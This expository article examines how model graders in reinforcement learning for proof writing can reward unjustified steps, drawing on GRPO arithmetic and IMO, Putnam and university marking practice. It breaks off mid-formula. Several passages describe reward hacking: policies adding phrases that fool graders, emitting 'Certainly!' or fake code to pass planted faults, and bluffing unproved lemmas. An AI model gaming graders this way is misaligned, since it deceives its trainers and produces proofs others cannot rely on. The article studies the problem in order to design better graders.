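# Proof graders for reinforcement learning and the problem of rewarded unjustified steps

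## What a proof grader rewards, and how a skipped step can score

A proof grader is a person, program or model that reads a mathematical proof and returns a score. Developers use proof graders to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many proofs, the grader scores them, and training makes proofs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the policy's only feedback, so if the grader gives marks for unjustified steps, the policy will learn to write them.

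Older training for mathematics used problems that end in a number, so a program could compare that number with an answer key without reading the working. Proof problems have no such answer to check, as Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) note in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, so something has to read the argument. This is usually a second language model, or model grader, because there are too many attempts for people to mark. In an NVIDIA training run that Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, each batch held 2,048 attempts, 16 at each of 128 problems. A model grader trained for the job is called a verifier.

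### Proof writing and proof checking in 2026

The best models now write very good proofs. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven marks each (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) applied a harsher standard to the 2026 problems, giving no marks to a proof that leaves an essential step unproved, and Claude Fable 5 still completed the contest. In research mathematics, OpenAI announced ten AI-written results in August 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of those results and found no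 surviving confirmed substantive error in any main theorem.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gave four commercial models 200 proofs and asked for a verdict on every step. Each model judged every step correctly in 72 to 80 per cent of the proofs. In one set of runs, all four made errors on the same 26 proofs, though some of these apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the benchmark's automatically generated labels.

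A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language, does not accept a proof with gaps. But the prose must first be translated into that language, which *LeanSide* (2026) says requires much finer detail than ordinary mathematical writing. Some problems cannot yet be stated in Lean because its library lacks the definitions, and *MathAdv* (2026) gives examples from Riemannian geometry. Translation is becoming easier. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that frontier models can translate research papers at a cost it calls "non-trivial but manageable", though not reliably on their own. Even after translation, the formal proof still has to be compared with the prose. In the *Magenta* (2026) pipeline, once Lean has accepted a proof, a model judge checks whether the formal version covers everything in the informal one.

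### The training loop

Two of the best-documented proof-writing models, Qu, Setlur and colleagues' *QED-Nano* (2026) and Shao, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of attempts at one problem, 16 of them in QED-Nano's case. The grader scores each. The algorithm then works out how far each attempt stands above or below its own group, a quantity called the advantage:

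$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Each update changes the policy's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how much any single update can reinforce an attempt. The updated policy then writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

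Suppose there are four attempts at one problem. The first is a complete proof. The second is the same proof, except that it asserts the key lemma (an intermediate result on which the rest depends) without proving it. The last two get stuck early. A strict grader might give 7, 3, 1 and 1. The mean is 3 and the squared differences from it average 6, so the standard deviation is about 2.45. A lenient grader that accepts the unproved lemma gives 7, 7, 1 and 1, with mean 4 and standard deviation 3.

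| Attempt | Strict score | Advantage | Lenient score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 7 | +1.63 | 7 | +1.00 |
| Key lemma asserted | 3 | 0 | 7 | +1.00 |
| Stuck early | 1 | −0.82 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Stuck early | 1 | −0.82 | 1 | −1.00 |

Training with the strict grader neither reinforces nor discourages asserting the lemma without proof. Training with the lenient grader reinforces it exactly as much as the real proof, which is reinforced less than under the strict grader.

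Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of stricter grading. On a harder problem, suppose none of the four attempts is complete and the best is the one with the asserted lemma. A lenient grader gives that attempt full marks, so the scores are 7, 1, 1 and 1. A strict grader gives it three marks, so the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The top attempt's advantage is +1.73 in both cases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the general effect, that a small spread within a group inflates the advantages. Strictness therefore helps little on a hard problem unless the grader scores the attempt with the asserted lemma no higher than the other failed attempts.

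In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token (a word or a fragment of one) in an attempt the same advantage, so the sentence that asserts the lemma is reinforced as much as the sound algebra around it. Training can separate the two only if, over many groups, attempts containing such a sentence score lower on average than attempts without one, which depends on the grader.

Graders can also affect which problems are used for training. If all attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. So Moshkov and colleagues kept only problems that their starting model solved in one to three of four tries, as judged by another model. A problem could therefore appear usefully difficult even if every accepted attempt was a bluff.

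### False steps, unjustified steps and permissible omissions

Real cases of an "asserted lemma" are less clear-cut than the discussion so far has suggested. A very short proof that 6 divides $n^3 - n$ for every whole number $n$ shows this.

> We can factor $n^3 - n$ as $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, a product of three consecutive integers. One of any two consecutive integers is even, so the product is even. It is clearly divisible by 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.

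A working mathematician would accept "clearly divisible by 3", but someone marking a first course in number theory may well object to it. The missing reason is that $n$ leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3, so the multiple of 3 is $n$, $n-1$ or $n+1$ respectively. Giving that reason is at least half the point of the exercise, and a student who writes "clearly" has not shown that they know it.

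If the line instead read "one of $n-1$ and $n+1$ is divisible by 3", the proof would contain a false step, because at $n = 3$ the two numbers are 2 and 4. The theorem would still be true, so a grader that checks only the conclusion would miss the error.

If the whole proof is shortened to "$n^3 - n$ is clearly divisible by 6", it makes a true claim but doesn't prove it. This is an unjustified step, which is a claim, true or false, that the proof relies on without giving a sufficient reason for it. The original proof also skips a step, since it never multiplies out the brackets to confirm the factoring. But that is a permissible omission, a step the intended reader can supply by routine means.

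Testing values of $n$ exposes the false step at $n = 3$, but it can't expose a true step that lacks a reason, because every test comes out right. To catch the missing reason, a grader has to judge whether the proof justifies the step well enough for its intended reader. An author can write "clearly divisible by 3" without further explanation in a research paper, but in homework the same phrase arguably leaves a gap.

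Specialists have the same difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an unresolved gap, which is a necessary step with too little justification for anyone to verify independently, from an expository omission, which is a missing derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim. When one of the OpenAI proofs called an optimisation "direct" and left out the working, they classed it as an expository omission unless a later calculation revealed a problem. Two assessors of another chapter disagreed about how much revision it needed. One asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones, saying the analytic passages were too compressed to verify, but gave no counterexample to any of them.

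People who run tests of proof writing try to specify in advance which steps need justification. The instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) let a model cite a theorem if it has a name and is famous enough for something like a Wikipedia page, forbid it to skip computations, and warn that the judge will assume the writer cannot explain any step left unexplained. Benchmarks for graders use different standards. ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with marked errors, does not count a missing reason as an error unless the solution fails without it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can differ on steps that are true but poorly justified. A grader's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on the benchmark's standard for justification.

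### Passing a gap and objecting to a sound step

A grader can err by passing a gap or by raising a false alarm, which means objecting to a step that is adequately justified. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of model graders on university mathematics, reports both errors. When asked to mark proofs of a false statement in algebra, nearly every leading model grader gave 0.9 out of 1 to arguments that relied on invented properties of polynomial rings, while human markers gave 0. On another flawed problem, some policies produced a correct counterexample, but model graders took marks off because the question had asked for a proof.

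Accepting wrong answers seems to be a more common error than rejecting right ones, at least when a model grades its own work. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checking its own olympiad answers flagged only 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected few of the right ones.

How much this harms training depends on whether the errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the grader passes a bad proof and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a good one. A good proof then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one $\rho^+$. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so the signal depends on the difference, $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out. With $\rho^+ = 0.3$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, $J$ is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still favours good proofs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports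 this with experiments in which the rewards came from unit tests on code. The best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5 to 30 per cent. It fell to 0.781 at 50 per cent, where the grader's verdicts are no better than a coin toss.

The calculation assumes that a bad proof's wording doesn't affect whether the grader wrongly accepts it. This is unlikely to be true of a model grader. If the grader tends to accept steps justified only "by a standard argument", the policy can make errors more likely by using that phrase.

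Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader notices a missing lemma 80 per cent of the time when the proof just states it, and 40 per cent of the time when the proof adds "by a standard argument". A proof scores 1 if the grader notices the gap and 7 if it doesn't. The version without the phrase then averages 2.2 marks and the version with it 4.6, although the mathematics is identical, so training shifts the policy towards adding the phrase. If the two versions are equally common at first, the grader's detection rate (its chance of noticing the missing step) starts at 60 per cent, which is what a test before training would have measured, and falls towards 40 even though the grader has not changed.

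Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained two small models on sums with decimals and planted faults in an otherwise perfect grader. One faulty grader passed any output that contained the word "Certainly". The models began opening their outputs with "Certainly!", and their true accuracy levelled off below what a clean grader achieved. When the word was "python" instead, the models learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether outputs that showed it were better or worse than average. Using the perfect grader for one training step in ten largely removed the plateau, but in most cases the models kept producing the rewarded behaviour.

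False alarms did much less damage. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject every correct answer in English, one of the models switched to Chinese and kept improving. Training moves a policy away from what the grader penalizes and towards what it passes, so false alarms tend to become rarer and false passes more frequent. If a grader always penalizes "clearly divisible by 3", the policy learns to write out the three remainders, which makes the proof longer but no worse. This requires the grader to accept some correct way of writing the answer. The grader that marked down the counterexample accepted none, since the only way to pass was to prove something false.

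Sums with a planted keyword are very different from olympiad proofs, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be there. The effect depends on an error that recurs, and proofs seem to supply one. When Moshkov and colleagues entered their system in the 2026 IMO, its internal grader and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32, while the official markers gave 30. The whole difference came from the same two problems, on each of which the official markers gave one mark. The difference was small, but the jury had not caught the internal grader's mistake.

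Developers have three broad remedies. They can deduct marks for unsupported claims, such as a lemma asserted without proof, and some designs give back some of those marks if the gap is admitted. They can give partial credit using a marking scheme that lists what earns marks for each problem, so that a proof loses the marks for the asserted lemma but keeps those for its sound parts. Or they can closely check a sample of steps, which takes less work than checking them all and means that any assertion might still be caught.

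## Competition marking at the IMO and the Putnam

Mathematics competitions have used deductions and partial credit for decades, and their markers have read many scripts in which students write "clearly" instead of proving a step. Developers of model graders have borrowed from the IMO and the Putnam in particular. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with twelve problems worth ten marks each.

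### How the IMO settles a mark

Each IMO problem has its own marking scheme, which lists what earns marks, what earns nothing and what loses marks. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a chief coordinator supplied by the host directs the drafting of the schemes, and the Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, approves them before the contest. The student's team leader and deputy then read each script, and coordinators, whom the host assigns to one problem each, read it independently. The two sides meet, agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7 and sign for it. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain responsible for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

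The olympiad coach Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025) says that meetings between leaders and coordinators are much friendlier than suggested by the joke that leaders are defence attorneys and coordinators are prosecutors. The marking scheme binds both sides, which leaves them less to argue about. The problem Chen coordinated in 2024 concerned a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The coordinators had to write its scheme before seeing any student's work, and the first draft took them most of a day. The scheme had items lettered A to K, but only two, worth one mark each, mattered for almost all scripts. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. In 2025 Chen several times had to fetch the problem captain to assure a leader that the scheme really was that strict.

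The IMO's regulations contain no general rule for marking a correct outline whose key claim has no proof, and as far as Chen (vEnhance, 2024) knows, the organisers don't publish the marking schemes. *Against exploitable rubrics* does describe a traditional convention. A solved problem gets 7, or 6 if it has a tiny slip that the contestant could repair, or 5 if it has a small gap away from the centre of the argument. An unsolved problem gets 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for less, and 0 for busy work. The marker therefore has to decide whether the missing proof is central. If the unproved claim is what makes the problem hard, the contestant hasn't solved it, and the outline gets 2 at most. Chen complains that recent IMO schemes have drifted from this convention, with more of them splitting the seven marks into chunks and adding up whichever ones a script contains, so an outline can earn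 more.

### The Putnam's missing middle

Putnam markers have less time than IMO markers and do not negotiate marks with anyone. In *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition* (2017), Kedlaya, Savitt and Walden describe teams of two or three people per problem, nearly all professors, marking about 3,000 papers in a weekend. They work from a prepared key, which they amend when unexpected solutions appear. They normally give only 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10. The organisers once disallowed marks from 3 to 7, but by 2017 they only discouraged them. As Kedlaya understands it, the restriction exists to save time, since every extra option slows down a decision.

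Savitt describes a 9 as more or less a full solution with a small calculation error near the end or a minor piece of justification missing. A script missing a major piece would presumably fall in the bottom group. Contestants may cite a named theorem if they use it correctly, but a common error is to claim that the result follows from a theorem without stating its hypotheses or connecting them to the problem. The Putnam also has no equivalent of coordination. MAA's *2025 Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025) state that scores are final and that the organisers consider no appeals, although the directors mark the top scripts a second time.

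Published scores fit this account. *The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* gives the average rank of contestants at each total score in 2010, from which we can calculate how many contestants got each score. Nobody scored 5, 6 or 7 points out of 120. Roughly 630 people scored exactly 10, the mark for one complete solution, compared with a few dozen each on 8 and 9 and fewer than twenty on 4. These are totals, so a higher score could still include a middling mark on one problem.

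Marks for single problems are easier to find at the IMO. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2025) lists all 36 marks of a team that came 38th. Of these, 34 were 0, 1, 2, 6 or 7, and two were 4. This is only one team, but its marks fit the pattern Chen describes.

### What the gap does to a bluffer

Suppose a contestant with fifteen minutes left has proved everything except one key lemma. They can admit that the lemma is missing or state it as though it were obvious. If the problem counts as unsolved without the lemma and the rest is worth 2 marks, admitting the omission scores 2. Bluffing also scores 2 if the marker notices, but 7 if the marker doesn't, so it can't lower the score. The gap in the middle of the marking scale makes a successful bluff more valuable, since it gains five marks rather than the three it would gain under a scheme that gave the unfinished proof 4.

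The gap does reduce the value of an unfinished proof. If the marker notices the missing lemma nine times in ten, the bluff averages 2.5 marks when a caught bluff earns 2, and 4.3 when it earns 4. The lower mark gives a contestant with four and a half hours for three problems more reason to spend the time finishing a proof. This is Chen's main argument for strict schemes. Chen calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it would encourage a contestant to do anything other than solve as many problems as possible.

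Chen gives the example of a geometry problem that students could in principle solve with coordinates. Alice sees that the algebra is too messy to finish and abandons the approach. Bob starts calculating, gets stuck after five pages and writes "simplifying, we get the desired result". By tradition, the IMO gives no marks for incomplete coordinate work, so Bob scores no higher than Alice. If such work earned marks, coaches would have to train students to write out calculations they had no hope of completing.

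### Devices that deny marks to assertion

Chen runs the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO) and publishes its marking schemes. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains how to write one. A scheme consists of checkpoints, each worth a fixed number of marks, and its writer has to decide how they combine. If the marks are simply added, a contestant can earn each checkpoint's marks separately. Many olympiad markers deliberately use schemes that don't work this way. For example, either half of a problem might earn 2 marks alone while both together earn 7, which markers write as "2 + 2 = 7". In one USEMO geometry problem, the three main steps are worth 1, 1 and 2 marks and a closing remark is worth none, but all four together make a perfect solution worth 7.

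Marking schemes also list work that earns no marks. Chen advises against giving a mark for mentioning a theorem, and prefers to give it for applying the theorem to the right object and drawing the conclusion. Similarly, in the tenth problem of the 2026 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, mentioning Kronecker's theorem or Dirichlet's theorem earns 0 without a correct statement and application (IMC, 2026). A 2021 USEMO problem asks for every $n$ such that $2^n - 1$ has exactly $n$ divisors. The correct list of answers earns 0, and so does a proof that odd or prime-power values of $n$ fail. Listing such items stops a lenient marker from inventing marks for them, even though unlisted work wouldn't normally earn marks anyway.

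Caps on partial credit keep small marks from adding up. In the IMC's tenth problem, a contestant gets 2 marks for completely solving either of two special cases, and no more for solving both. USEMO markers try to limit the score on any unsolved problem to about 2. Without such a cap, someone who made easy observations on several problems could outscore someone who had solved one.

Examiners deduct from full marks, so deductions apply only to essentially complete solutions. In the British Mathematical Olympiad, examiners following the UKMT marking guide first sort each script into "10−" (nearly solved) or "0+" (not solved), then apply the mark scheme for that group. On one geometry problem, an easily repaired error loses 2 marks, and omitting one direction of an "if and only if" loses 3. USEMO's 2021 scheme likewise exempts any script scoring 2 or less from deductions. A contestant in the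 bottom group can therefore assert anything without losing marks. Under all of these schemes, an unproved lemma never scores lower than an omitted one.

### The price of an unproved lemma

The IMC scheme specifies exactly how many marks a missing proof loses. Its seventh problem, worth 10 marks, concerns the area of a plane region that depends on a function. The central lemma is that the region always contains a trapezium or an hourglass. Stating and fully proving the lemma earns 4 marks. Bounding the trapezium's area earns 1, bounding the hourglass's area earns 3, and an example that attains the bound, with proof, earns 2. A contestant who states the lemma without proof gets half of its 4 marks, so an otherwise complete solution scores 8. A variant of the lemma is worth 5 marks, and stating it without proof loses 3.

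Other schemes charge different amounts:

| Problem | What an otherwise complete solution lacks | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| USEMO 2021, problem 2 | Proof of a short side fact | 6 of 7 |
| IMC 2026, problem 7 | Proof of the central lemma | 8 of 10 |
| IMC 2026, problem 7 | Proof of the variant lemma | 7 of 10 |
| USEMO 2019, problem 1 | All justification for a key similarity | 4 of 7 |

One form of the side fact in the first row is that $2^r - 1$ is a square only when $r = 1$. The one-line proof is that for $r \geq 2$ the number leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and no square does. Many readers would call leaving this out a permissible omission, but the scheme deducts a mark for it. The scheme also accepts a citation of Mihăilescu's theorem, a far deeper result about consecutive powers, as a correct proof. The difference in treatment is defensible, because the citation is a sufficient reason,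 but it shows how much marks depend on knowing the conventions.

The IMC scheme deducts 1 mark for a flawed proof of the lemma and 2 for no proof, so a contestant who can't prove the lemma does better by writing something that resembles a proof. This is reasonable enough when contestants and markers are human, since a failed attempt often contains part of the right idea and an experienced marker can usually recognise padding. But a policy trained on the same scheme would earn more reward by attaching a bad proof to every lemma it couldn't prove.

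### IMO-ProofBench

Google DeepMind turned olympiad marking into instructions for a model grader. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems with marking guidelines for each. They refer readers to an earlier version of Chen's guidance, and like Chen they observe that the great majority of olympiad scripts score either 5 to 7 or 0 to 2. Their scale keeps four marks:

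| Mark | Requirement in the grader's instructions |
|---|---|
| 7 | Complete, correct and fully rigorous |
| 6 | Sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps |
| 1 | Substantial progress that the problem's guidelines explicitly mention |
| 0 | No such progress, or a fundamental flaw |

Human experts could award any whole number from 0 to 7, but the automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, has to choose one of the four marks. It is a prompt that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, the problem, a reference solution, the guidelines for that problem and the attempt. The prompt instructs the model to verify every step and to be careful of solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Solutions with missing proofs of major components, unjustified claims or sketchy arguments are not eligible for 6 points. The next mark down is 1, so a proof that asserts its key lemma without justification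 loses at least six of its seven marks, compared with two out of ten at the IMC, unless the problem's own guidelines override the general scale.

Competition marking typically penalizes solutions like one by OpenAI's o3. The model was asked to find every strictly increasing function $g$ from the real numbers onto the real numbers with $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. It tried functions of the form $ax + b$, found $g(x) = 5x$, and claimed this was the only solution without considering any other kind of function. The answer is correct, but Luong and colleagues say the proof would earn few or no marks at a contest like the IMO.

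On the four-mark scale, a grader still has to decide whether "clearly divisible by 3" is a small gap or an unjustified claim, and that decision now changes the score by five marks.

ProofAutoGrader's average marks for models correlate closely with those of human experts. Over 14 public models, the correlation was 0.96 on the basic half of the problems and 0.93 on the advanced half. Over 170 of DeepMind's internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems. Each average covers 30 problems, so errors on single proofs partly cancel. The correlation also would not be affected if the grader marked uniformly too high. It is a good measure for ranking models, but GRPO depends on ranking several attempts at the same problem, where one wrong mark changes what training reinforces.

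Luong and colleagues tested models on a harder version of the task, in which they sorted single proofs into four categories. The test used 1,000 human-marked solutions, spread about evenly over the categories. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44 per cent of the time. These graders had no reference solution or guidelines, so the results don't measure how well ProofAutoGrader performs. They also don't isolate how much a marking scheme helps, because ProofAutoGrader's results were averaged and these were not. Newer models may well do better.

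The known errors go in both directions, with a general tendency to mark too high. In one problem, the solver must prove that $x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2 \geq xyzt$ for positive numbers satisfying $2(x+y+z+t) \geq xyzt$. One attempt "substituted" the standard inequality $x+y+z+t \geq 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$ into the condition to get $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \geq xyzt$. This doesn't follow, because $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$ and $xyzt$ are both at most $2(x+y+z+t)$, and that doesn't determine which of them is larger. With the values 100, 1, 1 and 2, the condition holds, since 208 is at least 200, but the new inequality would require about 30 to be at least 200. The human marker gave the attempt 0, while ProofAutoGrader's report repeated the substitution as a valid step.

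In one false alarm, an attempt at a geometry problem used an approach the guidelines didn't cover and left a necessary condition out of its key lemma. With the condition restored, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the proof was sound, so the human grader gave it 6. ProofAutoGrader labeled the argument fundamentally flawed and gave it 0.

### Safeguards that don't carry over

A developer can copy a marking scheme's zero-mark items, caps and deductions into a prompt, or have a model write the scheme, but the conditions under which human markers use a scheme are harder to reproduce.

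Contestants have no practical way of learning whether a marker will accept an unjustified step such as "by a standard argument". An IMO contestant submits at most six solutions and learns the marks too late to change anything, and nobody may take the Putnam more than four times. In reinforcement learning, a policy makes many thousands of scored attempts and learns by trial which unjustified steps are accepted. Because it learns from the marks, keeping the marking scheme confidential, as the IMO does, offers little protection.

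Chen worries about a mild human version of this. Marking schemes resemble those of earlier years, so someone who has seen a hundred schemes by one author knows what kinds of steps to try for marks. One IMO scheme gave a mark for proving that a certain simple case was impossible, and Chen's first thought as a coach was that students would now need to hear about items like that.

Training also lacks the dispute procedure. At the IMO, a leader has an incentive to challenge a mark that is too low, and the coordinators have to resist one that is too high. During training, usually nobody questions either kind of mark. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad has a standing appeal committee for disputes, but it must follow the approved marking scheme and may change it only in special situations, with permission from the Jury's chair and the chief coordinator. Such an appeal can correct a marker's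 reading of a script but will seldom repair a bad scheme. Adding a second model as the opposing side in training helps only if it makes different mistakes from the grader, and NVIDIA's jury of models missed the same errors as the company's internal grader.

Human markers can also adapt to a script nobody expected. Chen tells authors not to try to write a scheme that covers everything, because the problem captain can look at all the odd cases and mark them consistently. ProofAutoGrader grades each attempt separately against a fixed text and has no captain to consult about odd cases, such as the geometry proof that deserved 6.

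At the closing party of the 2025 IMO, representatives of AI companies went round with laptops asking coordinators to mark their models' scripts on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* objects that this wasn't coordination, since it involved no confidential marking scheme, no input from leaders and no discussion with the other coordinators to keep the marks consistent.

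## University marking of proofs

A lecturer marking homework usually has no jury-approved scheme and no coordinators to discuss marks with, and decides alone how much a student may leave out. Researchers in mathematics education have measured how much these decisions vary between lecturers. Their results matter for proof graders because developers judge a model grader by how closely its marks match human ones.

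### How far mathematicians disagree

In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) asked four professors to mark six undergraduate proofs out of 10. In a second interview they marked three of them again after reading one another's comments, and then marked a seventh. On five of the seven proofs, the scores differed by at least three points. The professors broadly agreed about what makes a proof good, and all gave little weight to notation and layout. In a poster on the same research, Moore gives four reasons for the spread. More careful reading would remove the first, slips in marking, but not the other three: different dispositions towards grading, different judgements about the seriousness of an error and the student's understanding, and context.

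Markers can disagree about even a single line of arithmetic. *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft) describes a student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, an invalid step that gives the right answer. Teachers marked this work out of 5, and no more than 35 per cent of them chose the same mark.

Mathematicians also disagree when they only have to say whether a proof is valid. For *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus. It used substitutions and limits to reach the familiar result that the integral of $1/x$ is $\ln x + c$. Hanna and Larvor report in *As Thurston Says?* that 29 judged the argument valid and 80 judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians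 did.

Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Hanna and Larvor are more cautious, pointing out that some participants may have read quickly, which makes it easy to accept an argument for something they already believed. Others may have meant that they could turn the argument into a valid proof. Quick reading can't be the whole explanation, because most of those who accepted the argument stood by their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They presumably thought a reader could fill the gap.

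This result concerns a single argument, and other studies have found much more agreement. But a benchmark that records one expert's verdict on each proof will sometimes count a model grader as wrong for giving the same verdict as a sizeable minority of mathematicians.

### The author and the course

Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, tested whether a proof's supposed author affects its mark. They interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about three propositions, each with a complete proof and a version with some details removed. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the shortened proof in a lecture. They then said that a student had written it, and asked for a mark out of 10. The mathematicians often gave the shortened proof full marks when it was a colleague's and a different score when it was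 a student's.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) went back to the interviews to find out why. One participant admitted reading a colleague's work on the assumption that it was correct. Five said that the gaps were not a big problem in a colleague's proof, and some thought a gap could be useful in teaching because it makes students ask why a step works.

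The first proposition is that if $n^2+1$ is a prime greater than 5, then $n$ ends in 0, 4 or 6. Its proof uses the fact that $n$ is even. One mathematician was happy for a student to go straight from "$n^2$ is even" to "$n$ is even", because anyone who wrote that "wouldn't say it without understanding it". Another said she would deduct heavily for a bare series of equations.

The complete proof of this proposition also contains the words "clearly divisible by 5", but they are harmless there because the proof has just written the number as ten times a whole number plus 5. The proof about $n^3-n$ had not given a reason for "clearly divisible by 3".

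The course also affected what a student could omit. The second proposition states that there are 100 consecutive integers with no prime among them. One participant would accept its shortened proof from a real analysis student but not from a student in an introductory proof course. Another accepted "serious gaps" in a final-year course if the idea was right, but wanted "crystal-clear arguments" in the introductory course because its whole purpose was to teach students to write them. Three participants marked exams more leniently than homework.

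Standards also changed within a single term. One lecturer marked generously for the first few weeks and then became stricter. Another left more details out of her class examples as her students matured, and expected them to fill these in themselves.

### Benefit of the doubt when the author is a policy

The belief that nobody would write a step without understanding it is a prediction about authors, and for students it may often be right. Suppose that 60 of 100 students know why $n$ must be even and 40 don't. Half of those who know the reason leave it out. Of those who don't know it, four assert the step anyway and the rest get stuck. The marker then sees 34 unexplained steps, 30 of them from students who could have explained them, so giving the benefit of the doubt is right 88 per cent of the time.

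Now suppose the 100 attempts come from a policy, and the marker's scores train it. Asserting the step earns full marks, so the policy starts asserting it in attempts where it used to get stuck. Once it does this in all 40, the marker sees 70 unexplained steps and is right about 30 of them, or 43 per cent. If the policy also stops giving the reason in the other attempts, all 100 skip it and the marker is right 60 per cent of the time. That is the share of attempts that could have explained the step, so the marker can no longer use the assertion to judge whether an attempt could have done so.

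A grader used in reinforcement learning also has less reason than an exam marker to guess whether the writer could have justified a step. An exam mark is partly a judgement of the student, so what the student probably knew is relevant. A training score is supposed to judge the proof, and anyone who relies on the proof later needs the reason to be there. The grading prompt that Qu and colleagues used for QED-Nano tells the grader to credit intermediate claims only if the proof justifies them, "not merely asserted". A developer who wants to know whether the policy can supply a missing reason can have it prove that step separately.

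### Method marks and marks carried forward

A method mark rewards the choice of a valid approach, even if the student doesn't carry it through. The early marking scheme in SUNY Geneseo's *ProofSpace* (2019) has 12 points, of which 2 are for choosing the right proof technique and stating its assumptions correctly. Another 2 are for setting out the proof properly, including the statement to be proved and the word "Proof". A student could therefore earn a third of the marks without proving anything. For later units, these two items are together worth 2 points out of 8, and the mathematical content is worth 4.

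A policy would soon learn to collect such marks, but once it had, they would do little harm under GRPO. If every attempt in a group earns the same 4 points for its opening, those points cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score.

Marks for individual steps are riskier. Under the rule in Illinois Wesleyan University's *How Are Proofs Graded?*, the marker first deletes any incorrect or unnecessary steps. If a necessary step has a wrong justification, the marker repairs it and gives at least half credit for the step. This is a humane way to mark a learner who can see where a proof is going. But a policy could write down the right sequence of claims, invent a reason for each, and get at least half credit. The policy could also add several guesses at the next step without losing marks, because the marker deletes the wrong ones.

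Many markers also give marks for later work that is correct given an earlier mistake. Talbert, in *Specs grading with the EMRF rubric, part 2*, describes a student who made a serious algebra error at the start of a recurrence problem, did the rest of the procedure correctly and asked for a higher grade. The student had a reasonable case, because the remaining steps of a calculation are often about as hard with the wrong numbers as with the right ones.

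In a proof, a mistake can make the rest much easier. Someone asked to show that 6 divides $n^3-n$ could assert that 12 divides it and correctly deduce that 6 does, even though the assertion is false at $n=2$, where the value is 6. If the grader gives marks for correct steps that follow from an error, the policy can earn them by choosing whichever false lemma leaves the least to prove.

### Negative marking of guesses

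None of these rules makes an unsupported claim score worse than a blank. Multiple-choice tests sometimes do this by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a question has $m$ options, a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $d$. A student who guesses at random is right with probability $1/m$, so guessing gains nothing on average when

$$\frac{1}{m} - \frac{m-1}{m}\,d = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = \frac{1}{m-1}.$$

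With five options, a wrong answer therefore loses a quarter of a mark, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. But a student who can rule out three options should still guess, because choosing between the other two gains one mark half the time and loses a quarter of a mark half the time, an average gain of 0.375 marks.

The same calculation works for a bluff in a proof. Let $g$ be the marks that a successful bluff gains over admitting the gap, and let $q$ be the grader's detection rate. If a caught bluff scores $d$ marks less than an admission, bluffing stops paying when

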